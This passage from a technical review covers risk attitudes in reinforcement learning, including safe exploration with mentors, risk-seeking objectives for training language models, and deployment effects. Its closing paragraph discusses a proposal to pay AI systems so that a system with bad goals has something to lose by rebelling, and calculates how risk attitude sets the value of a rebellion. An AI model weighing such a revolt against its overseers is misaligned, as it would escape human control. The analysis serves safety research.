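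A slightly weaker conclusion holds for weakly optimal agents, for which every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. An event is regularly accessible if the opportunities for it take up a positive share of all steps in the long run. A weakly optimal agent can therefore avoid a danger that it could reach only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

### Agents that are not optimistic

The proof applies to any agent that explores enough to guarantee optimality in every computable world, whatever its reason for exploring, so it does not depend on optimism. Two such agents, Inq and BayesExp, assign no extra value to uncertain rewards. Inq, which is strongly optimal under ordinary discounting, explores in proportion to how much it expects to learn. BayesExp, which is weakly optimal, explores whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a shrinking threshold.

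It is less clear whether Thompson sampling, which in a world without restarts draws a new environment every so often, is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues say it is, citing Leike and colleagues. But Leike and colleagues prove that the probability of being far from optimal goes to zero, which neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it. They also show that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, and leave open whether it is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues state separately that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even in worlds that violate the No Heaven Assumption. Leike and colleagues had already noted that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, in case it contains treasure.

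An optimist with a short list of hypotheses may be safer than these agents. The proof relies on far-fetched worlds in which trying something for the eleventh time leads to heaven, and an optimist with no such world on its list has no reason to make that eleventh attempt. Its guarantee then covers only the worlds on its list. The danger comes from requiring optimality in too many worlds, and optimism is one of several ways to meet that requirement. Cohen and colleagues therefore think AIXI may be reasonable to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high.

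### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose that an agent should aim to do at least as well as a mentor, rather than aim for optimality. Their agent, Mentee, maximises expected reward but never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets the mentor choose the action. They prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. In 20 simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, where a fifth of the squares were traps with a permanent penalty of 30 per step, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. It also beat its mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random, and it deferred on about 7% of steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, since Mentee may still walk into a trap that it wrongly believes to be harmless.

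Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend the protection to those steps by reversing Sunehag and Hutter's rule. Their agent collects world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. The agent is therefore averse to epistemic risk but neutral about chance within each model. It hands over to the mentor when a randomly drawn guess about the mentor and the world implies enough extra reward from doing so, or when every policy's worst-case expected reward is zero.

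The safety proof mirrors the incapacitation proof, except that this agent has to allow for the possibility that an untried action leads to hell, whereas an optimal agent has to allow for the possibility that it leads to heaven. For any event E that has never happened, consider a world that behaves like the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing observed before E can favour the true world over this one. If β is high enough, this world stays among the agent's models, so the worst case for causing E is zero reward from then on. The agent will then choose something else or ask the mentor.

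Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes E for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the agent's initial belief in the altered world. If w is 0.001, β = 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can raise w. The designers don't have to describe E, or even be able to recognise it, but they must trust the mentor not to cause it, and the true world must be among the agent's models.

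The agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the agent asks for help less and less often. It can also improve on the mentor's behaviour. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, the agent learns to favour the first. But the theorem covers good novelties as well as bad ones, so the agent is as unlikely to make an unprecedented discovery as to cause unprecedented harm. Cohen and Hutter also give no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level, and the computation is feasible only when the set of models is very simple.

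Results with a definite rate require stronger assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable in a world without catastrophes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use this result to also obtain low regret relative to the mentor starting from the same point. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this measure penalizes an agent for falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided.

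The algorithm proposes an action and checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks the mentor. This works only if advice that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and if the agent can tell which situations are similar. The bound on requests over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation, so it rises quickly with n. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 requests with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten.

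### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

An agent may not need a mentor if its designer can specify the harm. Sunehag and Hutter suggest an agent that first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in any environment on its list, then chooses optimistically among the rest. The guarantees for optimism then apply only to the remaining actions, and the best policy may require an action that was ruled out. In the heaven-and-hell example, the agent would rule out both actions and have to reconsider them.

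A milder version uses constrained Markov decision processes, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward and the average total cost of a run must stay below a limit. The agent is optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost, so it assigns each policy the highest reward and the highest cost that the data still allow. It then picks the policy with the highest assigned reward among those whose assigned cost is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.10. The agent can't yet use a policy with an estimated cost of 0.08, give or take 0.05, because the true cost could be 0.13. If the margins of error are right, every policy the agent uses stays within the limit, even while it is still learning.

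At the start, however, almost every policy could exceed the cost limit. Plaut and colleagues note that some work of this kind assumes that the agent already knows a safe policy and returns periodically to the start. If the safe policy has a cost of 0.02 and an untested one could cost as much as 1, the agent can use the untested one in up to 8% of runs and still keep its average cost within the limit. The data from those runs narrow the margins of error, so more policies become available.

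The agent can still miss a good policy if it cannot establish that the policy is safe without exceeding the limit, and the limit does not cover harms that the designer left out of the cost function. A limit on average cost also suits repeated, recoverable harm better than a single irreversible harm. If the limit allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal accident per run, an agent at the limit has a 63% chance of at least one accident in a thousand runs.

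## Language models trained for their best attempt rather than their average

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does little harm if a program can check and discard it. Developers now train language models with explicitly risk-seeking objectives for tasks like this, where one success among many attempts is enough.

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy that gives every possible response to a question some probability. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply the reward, usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, the common training method that POETS analyses, samples a group of responses to each question. In its simplest form, it gives each response an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average. Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with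 negative ones.

Developers measure the results with pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

### Why ordinary training narrows a model's answers

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two questions 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@32 is 97%. If training makes it always solve the first question and never the second, both figures become 50%. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average over six sets of mathematics problems, GRPO raised the pass@1 of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 9.9% to 11.8% but cut its pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%.

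Jiang and colleagues argue that training on average reward can make a language model's best answer less likely, and they attribute this to the model's starting point. A game-playing agent usually begins by acting at random, but a language model begins with strong habits from its earlier training. Suppose it gives an answer with reward 1 in 1% of attempts, one with reward 0.6 in 90%, and one with reward 0 in 9%. The average reward is 0.55, so the advantages (each reward minus the average) are 0.45, 0.05 and −0.55. In the simple model that Jiang and colleagues analyse, each answer has a score that determines its probability, and training changes that score in proportion to the answer's advantage times its current probability. The common answer's score therefore rises ten times as fast as the best answer's. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the best answer becomes less likely even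 though its score rises.

The objective in this example is risk-neutral. As with the hot-stove effect, the learning process produces behaviour that looks like caution.

Narrowing does not always happen. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports one training run in which GRPO improved a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, at every number of attempts up to 32, but the gain shrank from 23 percentage points at one attempt to 7 at 32.

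### The objective and its advantage formula

Jiang and colleagues replace the average reward for each question with the certainty equivalent under exponential utility:

τ log E[exp(r/τ)]

The average is over the model's own responses, and τ is the temperature of the exponential weighting. The paper's notation for the same formula is (1/β) log E[exp(βr)], so its β is 1/τ.

To train on this objective, one needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. If π(y) is the probability of response y, differentiating gives

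E[ τ exp(r(y)/τ) / E[exp(r/τ)] × ∇ log π(y) ]

The average of ∇ log π(y) is always zero, so subtracting the constant τ from the factor in front of it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes estimates less noisy. The result is the advantage

A(y) = τ ( exp(r(y)/τ) / E[exp(r/τ)] − 1 )

In practice, the average in the denominator is taken over the group of sampled responses. When τ is large, A(y) approaches the reward minus the average reward, as in ordinary GRPO. The method, called RS-GRPO, differs from GRPO only in how it calculates A(y).

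Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2, or τ = 0.5. A correct response then has exp(r/τ) = 7.39 and a wrong one has 1. With 1 correct response in 16, the average is 1.40, so the correct response gets 0.5 × (7.39/1.40 − 1) = 2.14.

| Correct out of 16 | GRPO, correct response | GRPO, wrong response | RS-GRPO, correct response | RS-GRPO, wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 2.14 | −0.14 |
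| 8 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| 15 | 0.06 | −0.94 | 0.03 | −0.43 |

RS-GRPO rewards a rare success more than twice as strongly as GRPO and penalises a rare failure less than half as strongly. If all the responses to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero under either method, so RS-GRPO cannot help with a question the model never solves.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and graded rewards

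With right-or-wrong rewards, the objective for a single question becomes

τ log(1 + (exp(1/τ) − 1)p)

When the reward is 0 or 1, the probability that at least one of several attempts succeeds rises with p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The best policy is therefore to be correct as often as possible, as it is under ordinary training. A risk-seeking agent differs from a risk-neutral one only when it can choose between a higher average and a wider spread, and here p determines both.

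The objective changes how much each question matters. It rises steeply when p is small and flattens as p grows, so the same improvement in p counts for more on a hard question. At τ = 0.5, a model that solves each of two questions half the time scores 0.72, while one that always solves the first and never the second scores 0.50. The two models score equally under the ordinary training objective. An objective that is risk-seeking about the responses to one question therefore favours even performance across questions.

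With graded rewards, such as the share of tests that a program passes, the objective can have a real preference for risk. At τ = 0.5, a model whose programs score 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a certainty equivalent of 0.72, although its average score is only 0.5. The objective therefore ranks it above a model whose programs always score 0.6, which has a certainty equivalent of 0.6. If the same program always gets the same score, a model that learns to produce its best program every time does better still, with a certainty equivalent of 1. The preference for erratic results matters when the model can't yet do that, or when the score itself depends on chance.

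### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues first tested the objective on a bandit with 100 arms and fixed rewards. The best arm paid 1.0, but the policy started concentrated on a group of arms that paid at most 0.6. Ordinary and mildly risk-seeking training both stayed at 0.6, while policies trained with τ of 0.25 or less reached the best arm. Similarly, in the example with three answers, the best answer still loses probability at τ = 0.5 but gains it at τ = 0.25.

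It can be proved that some level of risk-seeking always raises the probability of the best arm in one update, but that lowering τ beyond a certain point makes this increase smaller. The bandit policies with the lowest τ accordingly learned more slowly.

The next table shows pass@1 and pass@32, in percent, averaged over the six sets of problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO, τ = 0.5 |
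|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

RS-GRPO improved pass@32 by 3 to 5 points in these runs without a real loss in pass@1. With RS-GRPO, the 7B model at least occasionally solved 8% of the questions that GRPO never solved, while 3% went the other way. It also became less reliable on some easy questions, with 3% moving from always correct to usually correct and 1% moving in the opposite direction.

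The method did not always recover the performance lost in training. With hundreds of attempts per question, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B solved no more questions than they had before training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the best policy may be too far from where these models started for training to reach.

They also tried reducing the risk-seeking during training, either gradually or by switching to the ordinary objective, but no schedule gave a better pass@1 than a constant τ of 0.5. Even with a constant τ, training stops favouring risk on a question once all of the model's responses to it earn the same reward.

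### Training directly for the best of k

Other developers train on pass@k itself. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the gradient of pass@k for a single question is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). This factor is never negative, so the two gradients for a single question never point in opposite directions and, as with RS-GRPO, differ only in their weights.

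| Objective | Weight at p = 1/16 | Weight at p = 1/2 | Weight at p = 15/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RS-GRPO, τ = 0.5 | 2.28 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Pass@4 | 3.30 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Pass@8 | 5.09 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| Log of p | 16 | 2 | 1.07 |

A model trained for pass@k learns almost nothing from questions it usually gets right, whereas one trained with RS-GRPO continues to learn from them. Jiang and colleagues credit this for RS-GRPO's better pass@1. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two methods that trained for pass@4 reached a pass@32 of 51.0% and 49.8%, above RS-GRPO's 48.3%, but their pass@1 was about two points lower.

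Barakat and colleagues show that the extra weight pass@k training puts on hard questions can reduce pass@1, even though no single question rewards unreliability. All questions share the same model parameters, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. If learning a hard question interferes with many easy ones, ordinary training limits the damage because the easy questions also count, but pass@k training gives them almost no weight. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct was trained for pass@8 in five runs, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while average pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The measured gradients of the two objectives soon pointed in partly opposite directions, as this explanation predicts.

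The last row of the weights table is for maximum likelihood, which maximises log p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates this to a mixture of all the pass@k objectives, each weighted by 1/k, so that the question weights add up to 1/p. Exponential utility approaches the same relative weights as τ falls towards zero. In the paper's comparison, maximum likelihood outperformed PKPO, a direct pass@k method by Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis, even at pass@16, for which PKPO was trained.

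Part of this difference may come from how PKPO estimates its advantages. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) studies max@k, which extends pass@k to graded rewards by scoring a model on the expected best of k responses. In one standard form, a response's advantage is the expected amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 others. If four responses score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then at k = 4 the first has an advantage of 0.1 and the rest have none. No response has a negative advantage. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, and Jiang and colleagues found that PKPO quickly lost variety because it lacked negative signals.

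Takashiro and colleagues propose MaxPO, which subtracts a baseline so that the advantages in each group average exactly zero. This cut gradient variance by 77% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Relative to PKPO, MaxPO improved average pass@256 by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### The KL penalty as an exponential reweighting

An exponential weighting also appears in fine-tuning with no risk-seeking objective at all. Developers often penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, and so maximise

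E[r] − τ KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and τ is the strength of the penalty. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use the known solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ). By the dual formula for exponential utility, the value of the objective at this policy is τ log E[exp(r/τ)], with the average taken over the starting model's responses. This is exactly the quantity that RS-GRPO would calculate for the starting model.

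The formulas match, but the KL penalty does not make a model favour responses whose rewards depend on chance. Suppose one response always earns 0.5, while another earns 1 or 0 depending on a coin flip by the grader. Training with the KL penalty compares their average rewards, which are equal, so a model that began by choosing them equally often continues to do so. RS-GRPO takes the exponential of each reward received. At τ = 0.5, the exponentials average 2.72 for the fixed reward and 4.19 for the random one, so training favours the response with the random reward. The KL penalty reweights only the model's choice of response, as the soft Bellman backup does. RS-GRPO would also reweight chance outcomes in the grading, but there are none if the checker always gives the same answer the same score.

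Matrenok and colleagues prove that pass@k training with a KL penalty leads to the same kind of policy, but with a different effective temperature for each question:

τ / (k(1 − p*)^(k−1))

where p* is the success probability after training. A low effective temperature allows a large change from the starting model. The table gives the exact optimum for three questions at τ = 0.5.

| Success before training | After ordinary training | After pass@4 training |
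|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 45% | 39.5% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% |

The effective temperature under pass@4 is about 128 for the easiest question, so the model barely changes there, and 0.29 for the hardest. Training for pass@k is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with a stronger penalty on easy questions than on hard ones.

For graded rewards, training on max@k amounts to ordinary training on a convex transformation of the reward, and convex utility functions are risk-seeking. If the model's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, max@4 would be equivalent to rewarding the fourth power of the score. A certain score of 0.5 would then count as 0.06, while an even chance of scoring 0 or 1 would count as 0.5.

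This equivalence also reduces the computation needed for training. Matrenok and colleagues estimate each question's difficulty once from the starting model, then adjust the penalty or the reward and train with a standard method that needs only one new response per question. In validation tests, this performed about as well as PKPO, which needs at least k responses per question. On problems from AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics competition, models trained with k above 1 usually gained less than ordinary training when allowed one attempt but overtook it when allowed many.

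### Why entropy bonuses often fail in language models

An entropy bonus often fails for language models, although it works well for robots and might seem a simpler way to keep responses varied. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. An Atari game offers about ten actions, most of which let the game continue, whereas a language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, only a few of which make sense at any point.

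The bonus favours spreading probability over the nonsensical tokens. Suppose a model is certain of its next token and then moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. If the 1% goes to one sensible alternative, the entropy rises by 0.056. If the model spreads it evenly over 150,000 tokens, the entropy rises by 0.175, about three times as much.

Small errors then accumulate over a long response. If each token has a probability ε of being ruinous, a response of T tokens contains no such token with probability (1 − ε)^T. At ε = 0.001, that is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and 1.7% for 4,096. The formula assumes that one bad token ruins the whole response, which is too pessimistic for a model that can correct its mistakes. But as it predicts, entropy bonuses did more harm in experiments when responses could be longer. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, a mild bonus helped at a limit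 of 512 tokens and hurt at limits of 4,096 or more. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the strongest bonus tested reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens, and from 64% to almost zero at a limit of 512.

Huang and colleagues propose Trust Region Entropy, which rewards randomness only among plausible tokens. In one version, these are the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability.

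| Model and task | No bonus | Ordinary entropy bonus | Bonus among plausible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| 1.5B, Countdown | 64.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| 7B, mathematics | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| 7B, Countdown | 72.4% | 72.6% | 75.3% |

The ordinary bonus made little difference at this mild setting, and the restricted bonus helped modestly. Neither bonus rewards an answer for having an uncertain score. The failure occurs because the extra randomness makes the model's reasoning more likely to go wrong. This differs from the traps that a robot's entropy bonus can create, where the agent deliberately seeks states with more freedom. Matrenok and colleagues add that varied tokens rarely amount to varied strategies, so a model can reword the same failed approach many times.

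### Training on one problem to find one answer

The most openly risk-seeking system is TTT-Discover, described in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026). It continues training a language model, gpt-oss-120b, on a single problem to try to beat the best known solution. The model makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, at a total cost of about $500, and a program scores every attempt on a continuous scale.

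The objective is log E[exp(R/τ)], where R is the score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that no constant τ worked well throughout training. A low τ made early training unstable, but a higher τ gave almost no signal later, when improvements became small. For example, if the score is one over a bound, improving the bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876 raises the score by about 0.0003. At τ = 0.5, the better attempt would get only 0.07% more weight than the other.

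TTT-Discover therefore adjusts τ for each starting solution. It weights each attempt in proportion to exp(R/τ) and chooses τ so that the KL divergence of these weights from equal weights is log 2. If 63 of 64 attempts have the same score and one does better, the best attempt gets 31% of the total weight, however small its lead, and τ is about 0.3 times that lead. As improvements shrink, τ falls and the method becomes more risk-seeking per unit of score. K-learning also lowers τ as it learns, but it uses the exponential weighting to value uncertainty about rewards, whereas TTT-Discover uses it to favour the best of the model's own attempts.

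The system also reuses earlier solutions as starting points. It ranks each one by the best score it has led to, plus a bonus that shrinks as the system starts from it more often. The ranking resembles UCB1 but uses the best result instead of the average.

One test was Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs as rarely as possible. Mathematicians try to lower the upper bound on this frequency, expressed as a fraction of n. The best human bound was 0.380927, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.380924. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The same model reached 0.380906 with 25,600 independent attempts and no training, so the objective does not account for all of the improvement.

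TTT-Discover also set a record on one of two related inequalities, but not on the other. It beat the best human entry on one of two tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics processors, where its program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip and the human one took 1,371.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the H100 task with parts of the system removed. The table gives the fastest program from each run, timed with their own evaluator.

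| Training objective | Reuses earlier solutions | Best time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, adjusted τ | yes | 1,203 |
| Risk-seeking, constant τ = 0.5 | yes | 1,484 |
| Average score | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Risk-seeking, adjusted τ | no | 5,274 |
| Average score | no | 5,329 |

The risk-seeking objective worked much better than optimizing the average score when combined with reuse, but made almost no difference without it. These results come from single runs on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

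Rewarding the best attempt does not by itself keep the attempts varied. If each program's score is fixed, the model maximizes the objective by repeating its best program every time. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, observed this loss of variety when they ran TTT-Discover with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The entropy of the types of algorithm it tried fell to 0.65 bits on average over four problems, below the 1 bit of an even choice between two types.

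Riaz and colleagues' remedy adds an exploration bonus for epistemic uncertainty. They train five small sets of adjustments to the same model and reward attempts on which the five versions disagree about the next token. With this bonus, the entropy stayed at about 1.42 bits, and the best score improved on three of the four problems. In early trials the five versions soon became almost identical, so the bonus disappeared. Riaz and colleagues therefore added a term that forces the versions to respond to different features of the input. Young's doubts about ensembles apply to both the disagreement that vanished and the disagreement this term maintains.

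Yuksekgonul and colleagues justify the risk-seeking objective by arguing that discovery has no separate deployment phase. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy for repeated use, so its average performance matters. TTT-Discover keeps only the best solution, so its policy can fail on almost every attempt as long as one succeeds. This reasoning depends on failed attempts wasting nothing but computation and on the scores being reliable. If a flaw in the scoring program gave one bad solution a very high score, the objective would push the policy towards it just as it would towards a real discovery. Independent checks of the final solution therefore matter, and the team had outside experts or competition organisers review theirs.

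## What remains of the tendency when the agent is deployed

TTT-Discover's policy is no longer needed once training ends, but most agents are then deployed. A tendency from training can persist in several ways. A designer may remove a bonus but leave its effects in the agent's value estimates, or deploy the stochastic policy that an entropy bonus produced. A risk-seeking objective may have shaped the agent's weights, in which case there is no bonus to remove. If the agent keeps its bonus, unfamiliar conditions can make the bonus large again.

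### Removing the bonus

The effect of removing the bonus depends on where the agent stores it. UCB1 records each arm's average reward and adds the bonus only when choosing an arm, so in the earlier example, removing the bonus would make it switch from arm B to arm A immediately. Similarly, Mavrin and colleagues trained their driving agent with an optimistic bonus, but the rule the agent used after training determined how carefully the car drove.

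Other methods build the bonus into the values. SAC's critic includes future entropy bonuses, so its value for the bad state is higher than for the good one in the toy example from Zhang, Chang and Gao. The random policy goes to the bad state 57% of the time, and if the designer removes the randomness at deployment but keeps the critic, the agent goes there every time. Correcting this requires training a new critic, or training the old one without the bonus until its values change. DEVOTE avoids the problem by training a separate policy on expected reward alone.

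The data collected with the exploration bonus also remain after the bonus is removed, but their effect is mostly benign. Optimistic exploration makes the agent try uncertain options often enough to correct low estimates caused by early bad luck. Without exploration, the agent may keep avoiding a noisy option that is the best one, because early bad results stopped it from trying that option again (the hot-stove effect).

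Even with no exploration bonus, a greedy agent can still be too optimistic, because the highest of several estimates is usually too high. If ten options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.77 on average. The errors are largest where data are scarce, so the agent may favour options that were rarely tried in training. SAC usually corrects for this by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates.

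### Using optimism to learn caution

If an agent's exploration is separate from its final attitude to risk, it should be possible for the agent to explore optimistically and end up cautious. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that does this. It aims to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst cases, here the worst quarter. A coin flip for 10 or nothing has a CVaR of 0, because the worst quarter of outcomes all return nothing, so the agent should prefer a sure 3.

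The agent estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action. It then moves a share c/√n of the probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible return, where n is the number of times it has tried the action and c is a constant. Suppose c is 0.75, the best possible return is 10, and the results of the flip are evenly split. After four tries, the agent moves 37.5% of the probability, which leaves a 12.5% chance of losing. The worst quarter of outcomes then averages 5, so the agent prefers the flip to the sure 3. The flip's value falls to 2.2 after six tries and 0 after nine, while the sure 3 is still worth 3. The agent therefore tries the flip a few times, then settles on the sure 3.

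Keramati and colleagues prove that if c is large enough, then with high probability the estimated CVaR of a fixed policy is at least its true CVaR at every risk level simultaneously. They have no such guarantee for finding the best policy, so the evidence for the method comes from three simulations.

In one test, a machine passes through 25 states, and in each the agent can replace it or let it run. In the last state, letting it run costs 8 on average but the cost varies widely, while replacing it reliably costs about 10. The average over the worst quarter of outcomes, which is the CVaR used here, is at least 12 if the machine runs and less than 11 if the agent replaces it. The policy with the best average cost therefore never replaces the machine, while the policy with the best CVaR replaces it in the last state. The optimistic agent quickly reached the best possible CVaR. In a simulation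 of HIV treatment with uncertain drug effects, it also learned much faster than two agents that optimised CVaR but explored with ε-greedy.

The third simulation modelled insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. Keramati and colleagues tuned the agents on one simulated patient and tested them on three others. The table shows the share of episodes during learning in which blood sugar became dangerously high or low, averaged over ten runs.

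| Simulated patient | ε-greedy exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Both agents in the table pursued the same cautious goal, so the difference comes from how they explored. Optimism roughly halved the number of dangerous episodes, because the agent found a safe policy sooner. The exploration itself was still unsafe, and Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for settings where bad outcomes are not catastrophic.

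### Deploying the random policy

A designer can switch off an entropy bonus before training ends, or keep it and deploy the resulting policy. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) compared these choices in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*. Their agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid, collecting items that appear at random and vanish after ten steps. It receives a reward of 15 for each item it delivers and loses 1 for each move. They trained it with items that followed one spatial pattern and tested it on eleven others.

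The score measures the agent's gain over a simple rule that always heads for the most profitable item. A score of 100% means the agent gained as much as a SAC agent trained on the new pattern. The table gives the best result for each approach.

| Training | Score on new patterns |
|---|---|
| Entropy bonus early in training only | 20% |
| The same, with a risk-averse objective (τ = −0.5) | 53% |
| Entropy bonus kept to the end | 60% |
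| Some item locations in training replaced by random ones | 60–80% |

Enders and colleagues trained one agent with an entropy bonus for long enough to explore, then without the bonus until its policy settled. It coped badly with new patterns, so in this task the robustness came from keeping the bonus to the end. Keeping it also lowered the agent's score on the original pattern, while mild risk aversion raised it. They calculate that the risk-averse agent is the better choice if performance on the original pattern counts for at least 37% of the total. For each setting, they tested only the best of three training runs.

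The risk-averse agent's robustness is weak evidence about attitudes to chance in the environment. In theory, the objective applies exponential utility with a negative temperature to all uncertainty. But each step in the agent's stored experience contains only one next state, so the learning rule averages the exponentials over the agent's own next actions and then takes an ordinary average over next states. In effect, the agent is averse to randomness in its own actions but not to chance in the environment.

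Enders and colleagues expected risk aversion to help, so they tested no risk-seeking agents. The closest evidence on such agents comes from Ito and Kashima's pendulum test, where more risk-seeking policies performed worse with a longer pendulum.

A designer can also deploy only the policy's most likely action. This removes the randomness but keeps the values that determine which action is most likely. In the earlier choice between a sure 3 and a lottery at τ = 1, the soft agent would then never take the lottery, and the agent that plans by exact inference would always take it. Caution can also remain, as it did in the action-noise tests on the pendulum and the hopper, where the agents took their most likely actions.

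### A bonus that comes back

An agent that keeps learning after deployment usually keeps its exploration bonus, which is small only for actions it has tried many times. Suppose a UCB1 agent has made a million pulls of an arm that pays 0.6 on average, and someone adds a new arm that pays 0.5. After one pull, the new arm has a bonus of 5.3, although no reward can exceed 1. If its observed average stays at 0.5, the agent pulls it about 2,500 times in a row before returning to the old arm. Someone who had watched only the last few hundred thousand pulls would have had no reason to expect this.

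Freezing the agent's values prevents new bursts of exploration, but it can also preserve values that are still too optimistic. If training had stopped after Keramati and colleagues' agent had tried the coin flip four times, the flip's value would have stayed at 5, and the agent would have kept choosing it over the sure 3 indefinitely, contrary to its cautious goal. In a large problem, the agent will have tried many actions only a few times when training stops.

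Whether a returning exploration bonus is a fault depends on the environment. In a changing world, an agent needs one to notice that an option has improved. Where mistakes are irreversible, the agent should be careful in unfamiliar conditions, and a designer can use the same measure of novelty to make it careful, as Schubert and colleagues did. The argument here rests more on the formulas than on tests. Enders and colleagues' agents had no exploration bonus when they met unfamiliar patterns, so their poor results came from fitting the old pattern too closely.

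### Teaching a language model to avoid gambles

A language model in ordinary use has no exploration bonus, so any attitude to risk must come from its weights or its instructions. Training with other aims can change that attitude. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty consistently made them more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2–8% lower appetite for risk, and the models remained cautious when prompted to take more risk.

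Some researchers want to train such caution into AI systems. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying AI systems for their work, so that a system with bad goals has something to lose by rebelling. The payment needed depends heavily on the system's attitude to risk. Suppose a rebellion has a 10% chance of winning a large prize, and the system loses nothing if it fails. A risk-averse system with exponential utility at τ = −$100 values the attempt at no more than about $10.50, however large the prize. A risk-neutral system values it at a tenth of the prize, and a risk-seeking one at τ = $100 values it at the whole prize minus about $230. If exploration or best-attempt training left a system even mildly risk-seeking about resources, payment would hardly work.

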